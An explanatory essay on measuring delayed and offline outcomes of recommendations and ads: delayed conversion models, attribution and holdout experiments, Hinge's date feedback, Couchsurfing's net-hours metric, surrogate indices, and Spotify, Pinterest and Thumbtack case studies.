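Yasui and colleagues instead weight each recorded purchase by 1/P(recorded by now, given that the user buys) and each zero by the probability that it is a true zero. In the worked example, only 28% of buyers have bought after one day, so each recorded purchase counts about 3.6 times. Each zero counts 0.926 times. Out of 1,000 clicks, the 28 recorded purchases then have a total weight of 100, and the 972 zeros have a total weight of 900.

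To estimate these weights, the researchers took the data as it stood a week earlier and trained a model to predict which of the apparent zeros had since turned into purchases. In a 14-day live test on one campaign, the corrected model brought in 31% more conversions than the uncorrected one. It also spent 28% more, and the cost per conversion did not change significantly. The correction worked mostly by raising bids that had been too low.

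A less obvious problem with waiting is that it can skew the training data. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary neural network only on Criteo ad views whose outcome was settled, meaning that the user had bought or 12 days had passed. The training data therefore included recent views that had led to a purchase but left out recent views that had not. The network's predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, when only 4.9% of views led to a purchase.

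Their own method splits the 12 days into four windows. The researchers can use an ad view to train the part of the model for an early window as soon as that window has passed, even though later windows are still open. Each part estimates h, the chance of buying in its window if the user has not bought before, and the overall chance of a purchase is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

This doesn't require an exponential curve. The full method, which also learns from clicks, cut prediction error by 36.7% relative to always guessing the average rate, compared with 28.9% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network also reached 36.7% when the researchers only shifted its predictions up or down to match the right average, using labels that a live system wouldn't have had yet. So on these data, delay did most of its harm by making the network's average prediction wrong. The network could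 already tell likely buyers from unlikely ones about as well as the full method could.

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way late purchases can distort a system's predictions. The system it describes, built for the video app Kwai, checks each click after a short interval and learns about delays from purchases that arrive over the next 30 days. But the purchases that arrive on any one day come from clicks made on many different days. Suppose half of all buyers buy immediately, the other half buy a week later, and traffic has doubled over the week. Today's purchases will then include two immediate ones for every late one, so buyers will seem to buy sooner than they do. The system corrects for this using the number of purchases it expected from each earlier day's clicks.

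In an eight-day live test, with results counted after 30 days, conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. Those gains are small compared with the earlier ones, but Kwai's existing model already corrected for delay, so little error was left to remove. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990.

A refund can also reverse a purchase label. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) tries to predict purchases that won't be refunded, which means waiting for both the purchase and a possible refund. Most of this research treats the purchase as the final outcome because that is what the advertiser pays for. The benefit to the buyer depends on whether the product was worth having, and refunds are almost the only sign of that in a sales log.

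### Pricing an ad before knowing what happens next

Some advertisers want more than one purchase. Kuaishou buys ads to bring back people who have stopped using its app, and it wants them to keep returning. Whether they do depends heavily on the videos they watch after coming back, but the company has to bid before they have watched any.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Inaccessible Boundary*, use those later videos only in training. They first train a "teacher" model that takes what returning users watched as input. Then they train a second model, the one used for bidding, to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of those videos from information available before the auction, such as the user's profile and past behavior.

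They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen returner above a randomly chosen non-returner. For one-day returns, the ordinary model scored 0.730, the teacher 0.747 and the second model 0.737. So the second model achieved about 42% of the improvement in AUC that came from knowing the future. The rest presumably depends on things that nobody could predict from a profile.

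In a live test, the number of returning devices rose 20% among people who still had the app and 34% among those who had deleted it. Ma and colleagues don't report what either version spent on ads, and the test by Yasui and colleagues shows why that matters. Return visits are also only a stand-in for lasting value, a problem streaming companies have studied more closely.

### Whether the ad caused the purchase

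All these methods predict what will follow an ad. None of them establishes that the ad caused it to happen.

Advertisers have traditionally used a fixed rule to decide which ad gets credit for a later purchase. Google's help pages for advertisers describe a version that credits the last event before the purchase, with clicks taking precedence over views. In its examples, a click can get credit for purchases up to 15 days later, and a view for purchases up to 10 days later. Suppose a friend recommends a pair of shoes, and you search for the shop by name, click its ad because it is the top result, and buy them. Last-click credit attributes the sale to the ad, even though you searched for the shop because of your friend's recommendation.

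eBay tested this kind of ad in a large experiment and found that ads on searches for its own name did little, since people who typed "eBay" were already on their way there. The result got wide press coverage. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, estimate that 11% of firms in a similar position then stopped buying such ads. They found no sign that firms had begun running more experiments of their own.

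A system trained on last-click credit will direct ads to people who would have bought anyway. Suppose one user has a 40% chance of buying with the ad and 39% without it, while another has a 10% chance with the ad and 2% without. A perfect model of purchases scores the first user four times as high, although the ad raises the first user's chance of buying by one percentage point and the second user's by eight. Correcting for delayed purchases makes the 40% and 10% estimates more accurate, but the first user still scores higher.

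The remedy is for the company to withhold the ad from a random group of users, which advertisers call a holdout, and compare their purchases with those of the other users.

The difference is usually tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what people buy. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. Although most of the experiments reached millions of customers, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

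The 2013 working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* takes a typical retail campaign as an example. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Sales over the campaign period average $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

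With N people in each group, the expected test statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

For two million people split evenly, this is √500,000 × 0.35/75 = 3.3, enough to detect that the ads had an effect. With 200,000 people it is 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time.

It takes far more people to tell whether the campaign was profitable than to detect that it had some effect. Even with two million people, the 95% confidence interval for the return would run from roughly −49% to +99%, so the retailer still wouldn't know whether the campaign had made or lost money. Telling a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a difference of 7 cents instead of 35. Because that difference is a fifth of the size, getting the same test statistic takes 25 times as many people, or 50 million.

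Lewis and Rao think that comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't is worse than running an experiment. An ad that costs half a cent per person and earns $30 per extra sale breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it are already 10% more likely to buy, Lewis and Rao say, this prior difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. The figure of 600 is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which is a large difference for targeting to produce. If the targeted people instead have a 1.1% chance of buying rather than 1%, the prior difference is about six times the effect, and an analyst would still have to remove nearly all of it to see what the ad did.

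### Following people to the shop

Both last-click credit and holdouts need a record of the purchase, which happens on another company's website or in a physical store. On the web, retailers usually report purchases through a "pixel", a piece of the ad platform's code that they put on their pages. When a customer reaches the order confirmation, the code sends the platform a record of the purchase and an identifier from the browser. Retailers can also send purchase records directly from their own servers.

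To match a store purchase to a platform user, the retailer needs something that identifies the customer, such as a loyalty card or an email address given for the receipt. It can use a hash function to turn the address into a fixed code, then compare that code with those of the platform's users. In *When Less Is More*, Johnson and Lewis (2017) studied a randomized experiment on three million Yahoo users who were past customers of a retailer, and counted purchases both online and in its stores.

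Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* warns advertisers that conversions may appear in reports up to 90 days after the ad click, so recent results can look worse than older ones even if nothing has changed.

In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, which had let companies match an ad seen in one app to a purchase made in another. Apple offers advertisers delayed, aggregated reports instead, which can count purchases without showing who made them. Meta shortened its default window for crediting an ad, which now ends seven days after a click. At least 13% of the conversions in the Criteo data would have come too late to be counted in that window.

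Lost matches also make experiments harder. If a company can link only a random half of purchases to the people in its trial, the measured effect halves and the variance of sales roughly halves, so the trial needs about twice as many people. But the loss is unlikely to be random, since people who agree to tracking may shop differently from people who refuse.

Apple's rule addressed a real privacy problem. A pixel can report on every visitor to a page, including people who never saw an ad, and the page may be about debt or an illness. Hashing offers little protection, because a platform that already has someone's email address can compute the same code and find the match. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the online counseling company BetterHelp of sharing clients' email addresses and health information with Facebook and other advertising platforms, and the company settled. Holdouts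 have a privacy problem too, because to know what people would have bought without an ad, a company has to record the purchases of people it never showed the ad to.

### Purchases that never reach the log

Chapelle's model assumes that every purchase eventually gets recorded. Suppose instead that only a share q of them can be traced back to the click. Then

P(recorded purchase by time e) = p·q·(1 − exp(−λe))

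Over time, the share of users with a logged purchase rises and levels off at p·q. If 10% of users buy (p) and the company can trace 40% of purchases (q), the logged share levels off at 4%. It would also level off at 4% if only 4% of users bought and the company could trace every purchase. Purchase timing, which helped distinguish rare buyers from slow ones, can't distinguish these two cases because the traced purchases arrive on the same schedule in both. The company needs an outside estimate of q, which it could get by asking a random sample of users whether they bought.

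For most advice from an AI assistant, q is close to zero. Tannenbaum's shopping conversations contained no reported purchases, and a chat doesn't record whether the user's router was later repaired. If Chapelle's model were fitted to a thousand router conversations with no recorded repairs, it would estimate that the assistant never fixed a router. Another year of the same logs would only narrow the margin of error around zero.

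## Hinge and Couchsurfing, whose results happen offline

Nobody keeps a record of a first date, whereas a shop records its sales, even those an advertiser can't trace to an ad. If two people meet in a bar after a dating app introduces them, the app may record only that they stopped messaging each other.

Companies that arrange meetings have therefore tended to count what happens before people meet. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of published tests, describes two results that include contacts between users but no dates or hires. On a dating site, a new recommendation method raised positive contacts per user by 10.9%. On a job portal, a similar method more than tripled the chance that a user contacted an employer after seeing a recommendation.

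The dating app Hinge went further and asked people about the meeting itself. So did Couchsurfing, where travelers find hosts who will put them up for free.

### How "We Met" works

Hinge launched a feature called "We Met" in October 2018. It starts when two matched users exchange phone numbers in the app. Engadget reported at the launch that Hinge asks both users a few days later whether they went on a date. According to Hinge's current help page, the app also asks whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. Users who haven't met yet can return to the question later through their list of matches.

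Hinge doesn't show a user's answers to current or future matches. If a user doesn't want a second date, Hinge takes that into account when recommending new people. Users can also report bad behavior, such as a date who stood them up. Founder Justin McLeod told CNN that the company would act on these reports.

The answers could give Hinge information that it can't get from likes. *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024) reports that the app builds a "taste profile" from whom a user likes and who likes them back, then pairs people using machine learning and a variant of the Gale-Shapley algorithm. In the standard version, people on one side propose to their favorites, people on the other side keep their best offer so far, and those who are turned down propose to their next choice. The algorithm stops when no two people would both prefer each other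 to their current partners.

People give likes before they meet, so a user who keeps liking witty extroverts but never wants a second date with one will keep seeing more of them. Feedback from "We Met" could break that pattern. But Ventresca's description of the matching doesn't mention date feedback, and Hinge's help page doesn't explain how much weight it carries or whether it has improved dates.

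### What the 90% leaves out

Hinge said that in early tests, 90% of members called their first dates great and 72% wanted a second. Engadget's report doesn't give the number of people who answered or the response rate.

Even if everyone answered, the figures would be less impressive than they look. At least 18% of people must have called a date great without wanting another, so "great" is a weak standard. A second date also requires both people to want one. If 72% of individuals do, both do on between 44% and 72% of dates, and on about 52% if their wishes are unrelated.

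Not everyone answers. Hinge's timer starts when people exchange numbers, so Hinge may ask before they have gone on a date. Someone who is meeting their match next weekend has to answer "not yet" and remember to come back. This is the same censoring problem as with purchases that come weeks after a click.

A couple who got on well may have deleted the app by then, in keeping with Hinge's slogan, "designed to be deleted", but so may someone who had a miserable evening. If people who want a second date are twice as likely to answer as people who don't, 72% among those who answer means that 56% of everyone who went on a date wants a second one. If they are half as likely to answer, the figure is 84%.

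Because Hinge asks both people, it could estimate how many dates nobody reports. Suppose that each person reports a date with probability r, whatever the other person does. If both people report B of the dates and only one person reports another S, then

r = 2B / (2B + S)

total dates = B / r²

If 90 dates were reported by both people and 420 by only one, r is 30% and there were 1,000 dates, 490 of them unreported. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by checking how many fish in a second catch were also in the first.

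The method fails when a shared reason stops both people in a couple from reporting their date. If 200 of the 1,000 couples fall for each other and delete the app before answering, while the rest report as before, Hinge will see 72 dates reported by both people and 336 by one. It will again calculate that r is 30%, but conclude that there were only 800 dates, leaving out the 200 couples who were its best matches.

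### What a good match costs the matchmaker

When two subscribers start a lasting relationship, Hinge loses both of them, so retention falls when the service works. Its most expensive subscription cost nearly $300 a year in early 2024.

A simple model shows how much is at stake. Suppose a subscriber pays f a month. Each month there is a chance m that they leave with a partner and a chance q that they give up and leave alone. On average they stay for 1/(m + q) months, so

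revenue per subscriber = f / (m + q)

With f = $25, m = 5% and q = 15%, the average subscriber stays five months and pays $125, and 25% of subscribers find a partner. If better matching doubles m to 10%, then 40% find a partner, but the average subscriber stays four months and pays $100.

McLeod's answer is that good results bring in more users. He told Fortune that user growth is "the lifeblood of our company" and that people who get more dates tell their friends. To include this in the model, suppose that everyone who leaves with a partner brings in s new subscribers, who bring in others at the same rate. The total value L of a subscriber is then their own payments plus the value of the people they bring in:

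L = f / (m + q) + s × m / (m + q) × L

which simplifies to

L = f / (q + (1 − s)m)

If q stays the same, better matching increases revenue only when s is greater than 1. Word of mouth would have to replace each person who leaves happily with more than one new paying subscriber, which is a lot to expect.

The condition is easier to meet if better matching also stops people from giving up. With s = 0.5, a subscriber in the example is worth $143. If m doubles to 10% and q falls from 15% to 10%, the value rises to $167. If q falls only to 12.5%, the value stays at $143. The case for good matching is stronger when disappointed users can easily switch to a competing app and when a good reputation lets the company charge more. But each couple who leave also make the pool slightly smaller for everyone else.

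Hinge has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't prove it holds back good matches. Users on TikTok have accused it of doing so because it puts some sought-after people in a separate feed, where others can reach them only by sending a "Rose". Users get one free Rose a week, and three more cost about $10. McLeod denies that the algorithm steers people toward paying. The complaints are weak evidence, since popular people would be hard to match with on any app. Hinge's direct revenue grew 44% year over year in the third quarter of 2023, which is consistent with McLeod's account, but Hinge could also have increased revenue by getting better at selling Roses.

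McLeod's argument also concerns dates rather than relationships, which are where the conflict lies. Someone who has a pleasant first date every week and never finds a partner is an ideal subscriber, with a low q and an m of zero. "We Met" would record each of those dates as a success. To find out whether its matches last, Hinge would have to ask people months after they left, probably by email, and include those who left without a partner.

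### Couchsurfing's net hours

Couchsurfing was less likely than a dating app to lose users by serving them well, because someone who enjoys a stay in Lisbon may want another in Prague. Researchers at Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, analyzed data on American members up to 2009 and found that people with good experiences were more likely to use the service again. Repeat use is therefore a better proxy for success for Couchsurfing than for a dating app. Even so, Couchsurfing began measuring the meetings themselves in 2007.

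RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman* credits Edelman, a designer and philosopher who worked at Couchsurfing, with developing its metrics. The designer Tristan Harris gives the fullest account of the calculation in *How better tech could protect us from distraction*. He says the company used the number of days a guest and host spent together to estimate the hours, and asked both how positive the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website, which it counted as a loss. The result was called "net orchestrated conviviality". The Garrison Institute's *Aligning Technology with Humanity* (2017) adds that the ratings used a numerical scale, though it reverses the subtraction.

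Neither account explains how a rating changed the number of hours. The simplest rule would multiply the hours by a weight w between 0 (worthless) and 1 (wonderful):

net hours = sum of (w × hours together) − hours on the site

Suppose a guest stays two nights and the company estimates that the guest and host spent 12 hours together. The guest's rating gives a weight of 0.9, and the host's gives 0.7. A second traveler spends five hours writing to hosts and finds nowhere to stay.

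| | Weighted hours together | Hours on the site | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | 10.8 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Host | 8.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Traveler who finds no host | 0 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Total | 19.2 | 9 | 10.2 |

The net-hours metric counts the search by the traveler who found nothing as a loss. An engagement metric would count all nine hours on the site in Couchsurfing's favor and make that traveler look like its keenest user.

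The metric has faults. The number of nights a guest stays is a poor guide to the hours guest and host spend together. *Rating Friends Without Making Enemies* (Adamic, Lauterbach and colleagues, 2011) reports an interview with a member who arrived in Brussels at nine in the morning. Her host handed over his keys, went to work and said he and his wife would be back after five. Long stays also count for too much, since a dull week can easily outscore a wonderful evening. Because the weights can't go below zero, a frightening night lowers the score only by the time spent arranging it. The subtraction also penalizes the time hosts spend checking a stranger's profile, which is time well used.

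Harris describes the result as hours that "would have never existed" without Couchsurfing, but the formula can't support that claim. Without a host, the guest might have spent the evening with people at a hostel. The formula doesn't subtract those hours, so it overstates what Couchsurfing added.

### Guests and hosts who stay polite

The metric also depended on honest ratings. Couchsurfing's members left each other public references marked positive, neutral or negative, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones by 2,500 to 1. Harris doesn't say whether the metric used these references or separate private questions, but the references show how ratings can skew positive when the person being rated can read them.

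Adamic and colleagues surveyed 527 Couchsurfing members in 2010. 51.3% said they sometimes left no reference because they were too busy, while 31.7% mentioned a neutral experience and 12.1% a negative one. Some feared a bad reference in return, and many thought the other person hadn't behaved badly enough to deserve one. One woman said she was almost raped. She told the company but was too frightened to write about it publicly.

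Hosts left a positive reference for 87.7% of their guests. If 12.1% of the remaining cases were bad experiences, then about 1.5% of stays went badly, roughly 40 times the rate that the public references imply. This estimate is rough because the 12.1% is a share of members, not stays. Teng, Lauterbach and Adamic point out in *I rate you. You rate me. Should we do so publicly?* that the data mixes neutral references with missing ones, so the company couldn't have worked out the rate from its own records.

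Couchsurfing members were more candid in private. They could also rate how much they trusted someone without other members seeing the rating, and 6% of those ratings were "I do not trust this person". Hinge's decision to keep date feedback private therefore seems sound. It removes the fear of retaliation, but Hinge still misses feedback from people who have deleted the app.

### What became of the metric

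Couchsurfing could count time on its site as a negative because it didn't depend on advertising. Members could pay to verify their identity, and The Magazine reports that these contributions grew from $3,500 in 2004 to nearly $2 million in 2010. According to Input's *Rise and ruin of Couchsurfing*, the founders had also considered an Airbnb-like revenue model, but most of them thought it would make hospitality too transactional.

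In 2011 Couchsurfing became a for-profit company backed by venture capital. *CouchSurfing links like-minded locals* (2011), a news report from that August, lists its achievements as three million members and 5.6 million "culturally-infused experiences". The count of experiences doesn't subtract bad stays or wasted searches. It is unclear when the company stopped calculating net hours. Couchsurfing now relies on membership fees, and it says it was guided by one question when it rebuilt its platform in May 2026, "will this actually bring people together?" Its account of the rebuild doesn't mention net hours.

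*Quality Standards, Service Orientation, and Power in Airbnb and Couchsurfing* finds that Couchsurfing declined as Airbnb grew. Competition from Airbnb could have hurt Couchsurfing whatever it measured, so the decline isn't evidence against the metric.

In a 2016 talk called "Is Anything Worth Maximizing?", Edelman extended the idea to other technology companies, proposing that they measure "time well spent" through surveys. As he explains on The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 34*, an interviewer asks people what they did yesterday and whether it was a better use of the time than anything else they could have done. Only time that passes this test counts. Unlike Couchsurfing's formula, the survey accounts for what else people could have done, but they have to guess whether it would have been better. Edelman thinks many would struggle with the question. For example, someone who believes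 they should always be productive might dismiss an evening they found meaningful. He says that Facebook's News Feed and some teams at Apple and Google adopted the approach.

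## Streaming and discovery apps that predict later return

Hinge and Couchsurfing asked people how their meetings had gone. Engineers at most large recommenders instead forecast whether a user will come back over the following days or weeks, and reward the system for recommendations that raise the forecast. This is the industry's most common way to address the problems with using clicks to judge recommendations, partly because a company can log every return without surveying users.

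It takes weeks to observe whether users return, so engineers need an early measurement to use instead. Medical researchers have long had the same problem. For example, they use tumor size as a surrogate for survival, and statisticians have worked out when this is safe.

### From early measurements to a later effect

Technology companies often cite the method in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), which combines two datasets. In the first, researchers give a treatment, such as a training course or a new home page, to randomly chosen people and record some early measurements but not the later outcome. The second, drawn from other records, includes both the early measurements and the later outcome, but not who got the treatment.

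From these other records, the researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the later outcome to expect for a person with early measurements s and background x:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment:

estimated long-term effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

If each extra recipe saved in the first week is associated with 0.2 more visits over two months, and a new home page raises first-week saves by 0.5 per person, the estimated effect is 0.1 more visits per person.

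Besides random assignment, the method needs two conditions. The surrogacy condition, which Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is that among people with the same early measurements and background, the treatment has no further effect on the later outcome:

P(Y | S, X, treated) = P(Y | S, X, untreated)

The second condition, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the later outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

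Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a program that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 were in a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. They wanted to recover the program's effect on employment over nine years, which was 6.4 percentage points.

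| Quarters of data used | Early effect, assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the early effect was nearly double the true one because the program's advantage later faded. The index's standard error was also 35% smaller than the nine-year measurement's, because the index leaves out chance events in later years.

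The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the long-term effect. Stopping after three would have underestimated it by a third. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have passed such tests. They also tested the two conditions directly and found that, with six quarters of data, surrogacy held up but comparability failed. The employment rate of Riverside's participants over the nine years was about one percentage point lower than that of people elsewhere with the same early record. Such a gap has little effect on the estimate if it is the same for everyone, because subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels it out.

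The result depends mostly on the conditions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they would not show whether the program helped.

Some commercial evidence also supports the method. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting rules tuned directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice.

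### Two ways for surrogacy to fail

Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait ad. Suppose that 10% of the people who clicked on past ads bought the product, and nobody else did. A clickbait ad raises clicks from 20 to 50 per thousand viewers, so an index based on clicks predicts five purchases instead of two. But the 30 extra people clicked out of curiosity, and there are still two purchases. People who clicked on the clickbait ad are therefore less likely to buy than people who clicked on earlier ads, which violates the surrogacy assumption. Adding time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, because curious people leave quickly. More measurements also helped with the job-training data, where *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) found that an index of employment, earnings and welfare receipt came closer to GAIN's true effect than one based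 on employment alone.

A hidden trait can also break the condition. Keen cooks save many recipes and visit often, so saves predict visits. A bigger save button could make everyone save more, but it wouldn't turn them into keen cooks, so the extra saves might bring no extra visits. Assigning the button at random doesn't solve this, because the saves in the older records weren't randomly assigned.

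In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) found that hidden traits could bias the standard index in data from Job Corps, an American training program. Their correction came close to the experimental results, but it needs two more kinds of measurement that reflect the hidden trait, such as test scores from before the training and a survey of motivation afterward. It also assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements. Nobody can check that assumption without waiting for the outcome, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

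### Spotify's podcasts

Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to. In 2023 its researchers defined a show's "stickiness" as the average number of days a listener returned to it in the 59 days after first hearing it. The median show in their data scored 3.4. Spotify couldn't measure a show's stickiness while the show was still new, because doing so took two months.

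In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by revising an estimate every day. Each listener's record was a row of 59 ones and zeros, filled in one day at a time. They used 200 earlier shows to learn how the first days of these records related to the rest.

With a single early measurement, the update would look like this:

new estimate = m + k × b × (x − x₀)

Here m is the average stickiness of past shows, x is the average number of days on which the new show's listeners came back in the first week, and x₀ is the same average for past shows. The number b is how much extra stickiness went with each extra first-week day in the past. The factor k, between 0 and 1, reflects how far to trust the sample:

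k = s² / (s² + v/n)

where s² is the variance between shows, v is the variance between listeners and n is the number of listeners.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m = 3.5, b = 2.5 and x₀ = 1, and that the new show's listeners came back on an average of 1.4 days. If s² = 0.04, v = 2 and there are only 50 listeners, k is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 4.0 days. With 5,000 listeners, k is 0.99 and the estimate is 4.5 days. The real method does this for all 59 days together, using whatever part of each record is available so far.

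A bandit algorithm learns which options work best while choosing among them. For each show, Spotify's algorithm drew a random value from the range of plausible stickiness, then recommended the show with the highest value. Shows with few listeners have wide ranges, so the algorithm sometimes recommended them and learned more about them.

In 8.77 million listener records, the first eight days accounted for half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month for 95%. The researchers then used recorded listening to simulate 180 days of recommendations from 200 new shows. The algorithm with daily updates performed almost as well as one that had every complete record immediately. An algorithm that had to wait for complete records chose badly for the first two months. One that used only second-day returns kept pace with the daily-update algorithm for about a month, then stopped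 improving. A weekly show has no new episode on the second day, so even loyal listeners may not return then.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, report a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users. It concerned a row of podcasts on Spotify's home page, which the app ranked by

score = chance of trying the show × expected days of listening over 60 days

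A show that 10% of people would try and then listen to on three days scores 0.3, while one that 5% would try and then listen to on eight days scores 0.4 and ranks higher. The old version used the same score but learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and it gave newer shows a default value. With daily updates, each display of a recent show led to nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more days of listening. Across all shows, days of listening rose 7% while first listens fell slightly, and Spotify adopted the method.

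The live version didn't deliberately try out uncertain shows, so its success is evidence more for the forecast than for the bandit. The forecast depends on past shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the algorithm had learned from those shows with an uninformative starting point, it did about as badly in simulations as an algorithm that waited 60 days. If new shows began to attract audiences in a different way, comparability would fail here too.

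The test also credits a recommendation with all 60 days of listening if the user clicked on it. Some of those users would have found the show anyway, and some gave up another podcast to make time for it. This row's results therefore don't measure how much total listening increased or whether users were better off.

### Pinterest's search for early signs

Spotify could use the first days of the same listening record as an early measurement, but Pinterest's engineers had to search for one. Wang and colleagues combined 174 measures of activity into about 1,000 candidates. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, they looked for behavior on a given day that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active.

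Raw counts were misleading because people who see more images also click on more of them. Suppose someone usually clicks on 10 images out of 100, and one day clicks on 24 out of 300. Clicks have more than doubled, but the click rate has fallen from 10% to 8%. When the engineers divided each count by the number of images seen and compared the result with the user's own recent norm, clicks and brief looks at many different topics, which had seemed to predict more activity in the following weeks, now predicted less. Saving images and following one image to others like it predicted more activity with either measure. The forecasts were modestly accurate, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.70.

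Wang and colleagues also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions. The median gap before returning was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. They describe deeper actions as leading to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster returns, but acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Keen users may simply take deeper actions, stay longer and return sooner.

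Live tests with random assignment can separate these explanations. In one at Pinterest, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and time in the app by 0.10%. But a session counts as successful if the user saves, searches, clicks or opens an image, which covers nearly anything a person might do in the app.

Another Pinterest test penalized images that people opened and closed within a second. Early average results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active and less likely to return. For these users, views longer than half a second already tended to lead to further engagement, so the penalty had been demoting images they liked. After the engineers lowered the cutoff to half a second, return trends were positive for both frequent and less frequent users, and time in the app rose 0.35%.

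### A long term that lasts about an hour

Some engineers use "long-term" for much shorter periods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender developed at the Russian company VK that aims at "long-term user satisfaction". Each track earns one point if the listener likes it, plus up to a tenth of a point in proportion to how much of it they play. As in Pinterest's reward, later steps count for less and the total covers only one session. Reinforcement learning researchers call this total the "return", a term unrelated to whether the listener comes back.

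Each track counts 10% less than the one before, so a track 20 places later, an hour away if tracks last three minutes, has 12% of the weight. The system receives the same reward for a session whether the listener then deletes the app or comes back every day.

Even within a session, the gain is uncertain. The researchers' preferred estimate is that the system earned 0.631 points per session, 2% more than one trained only on tracks that people had liked or finished. Another estimate was 1.47, although the sessions in the data averaged 0.59. All these numbers come from recorded sessions and a model of how listeners respond, with no live test.

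### Notifications that ranked in the wrong order

Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, wanted to learn which of about five push notifications to send each user. The outcome it cared about took 30 days to measure, so it trained its system on a signal from the same day. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) found in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* that users who gave the early signal were more likely to convert later, but the messages that produced the most early signals tended to produce the fewest conversions, with a correlation across messages of about −0.8.

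These two facts sound contradictory, but an invented example with 1,000 recipients per message shows how both can be true.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People who tap | 200 | 100 |
| Tappers who later hire someone | 20 | 30 |
| Others who later hire someone | 8 | 9 |
| Total hires | 28 | 39 |

Across both messages, 17% of users who tap hire someone, compared with 1% of those who don't. A team that checked only this would approve taps as a reward, and the system would learn to send message A, which leads to 11 fewer hires per thousand than the other message. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. To detect it, a team has to compare the averages for each message as well as comparing individual users.

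With only five messages, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would turn up about one time in fifteen even if the two rankings were unrelated. Lee and colleagues call the finding directional and support it with simulations where they knew the truth. In one simulation, an early signal had a correlation with the outcome of 0.77 across users but −1 across messages, and a system that maximized that signal did 50% worse than random choice.

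They found other ways in which recorded data can mislead a team that is choosing a reward:

- If the log comes from five messages sent at random, a new policy agrees with the log only about a fifth of the time, and only those cases directly show how it would have done. Estimates are therefore noisy. At Thumbtack, a careless confidence interval could make every candidate reward look like an improvement, while a correct one showed that none had detectably beaten the existing system.
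- A narrow interval can also be wrong. On click records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, one method gave an interval about 20 times narrower than the alternatives, and it excluded the true value.
- Messages can perform equally well on average even if different people respond to different ones. In a simulation of this kind, the usual test found no difference between messages, although matching them to users would have doubled the success rate.
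- Two rewards can look equally good on a complete log but teach a live system at different speeds. When one reward was observable for every user and the other for only 10%, both eventually led to the same choices, but the first was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on.

Thumbtack then ran a new test with a reward chosen using these checks. A one-day signal would again have favored messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the new system brought no overall business gain, apparently because the messages were too similar in the group that produced most conversions. The company didn't randomly assign some users to the old reward and others to the new one, so it hasn't shown that choosing the better reward helps.

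### Are return visits a good target?

The best argument for using return visits as a signal is that people rarely go back to something that doesn't help them. A return also comes later than a click, so it can reflect outcomes that no signal from the original session could. For example, someone who cooked a recipe from Pinterest and threw the meal away knows that when deciding whether to open the app again. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it treats a return to ChatGPT as a sign of usefulness.

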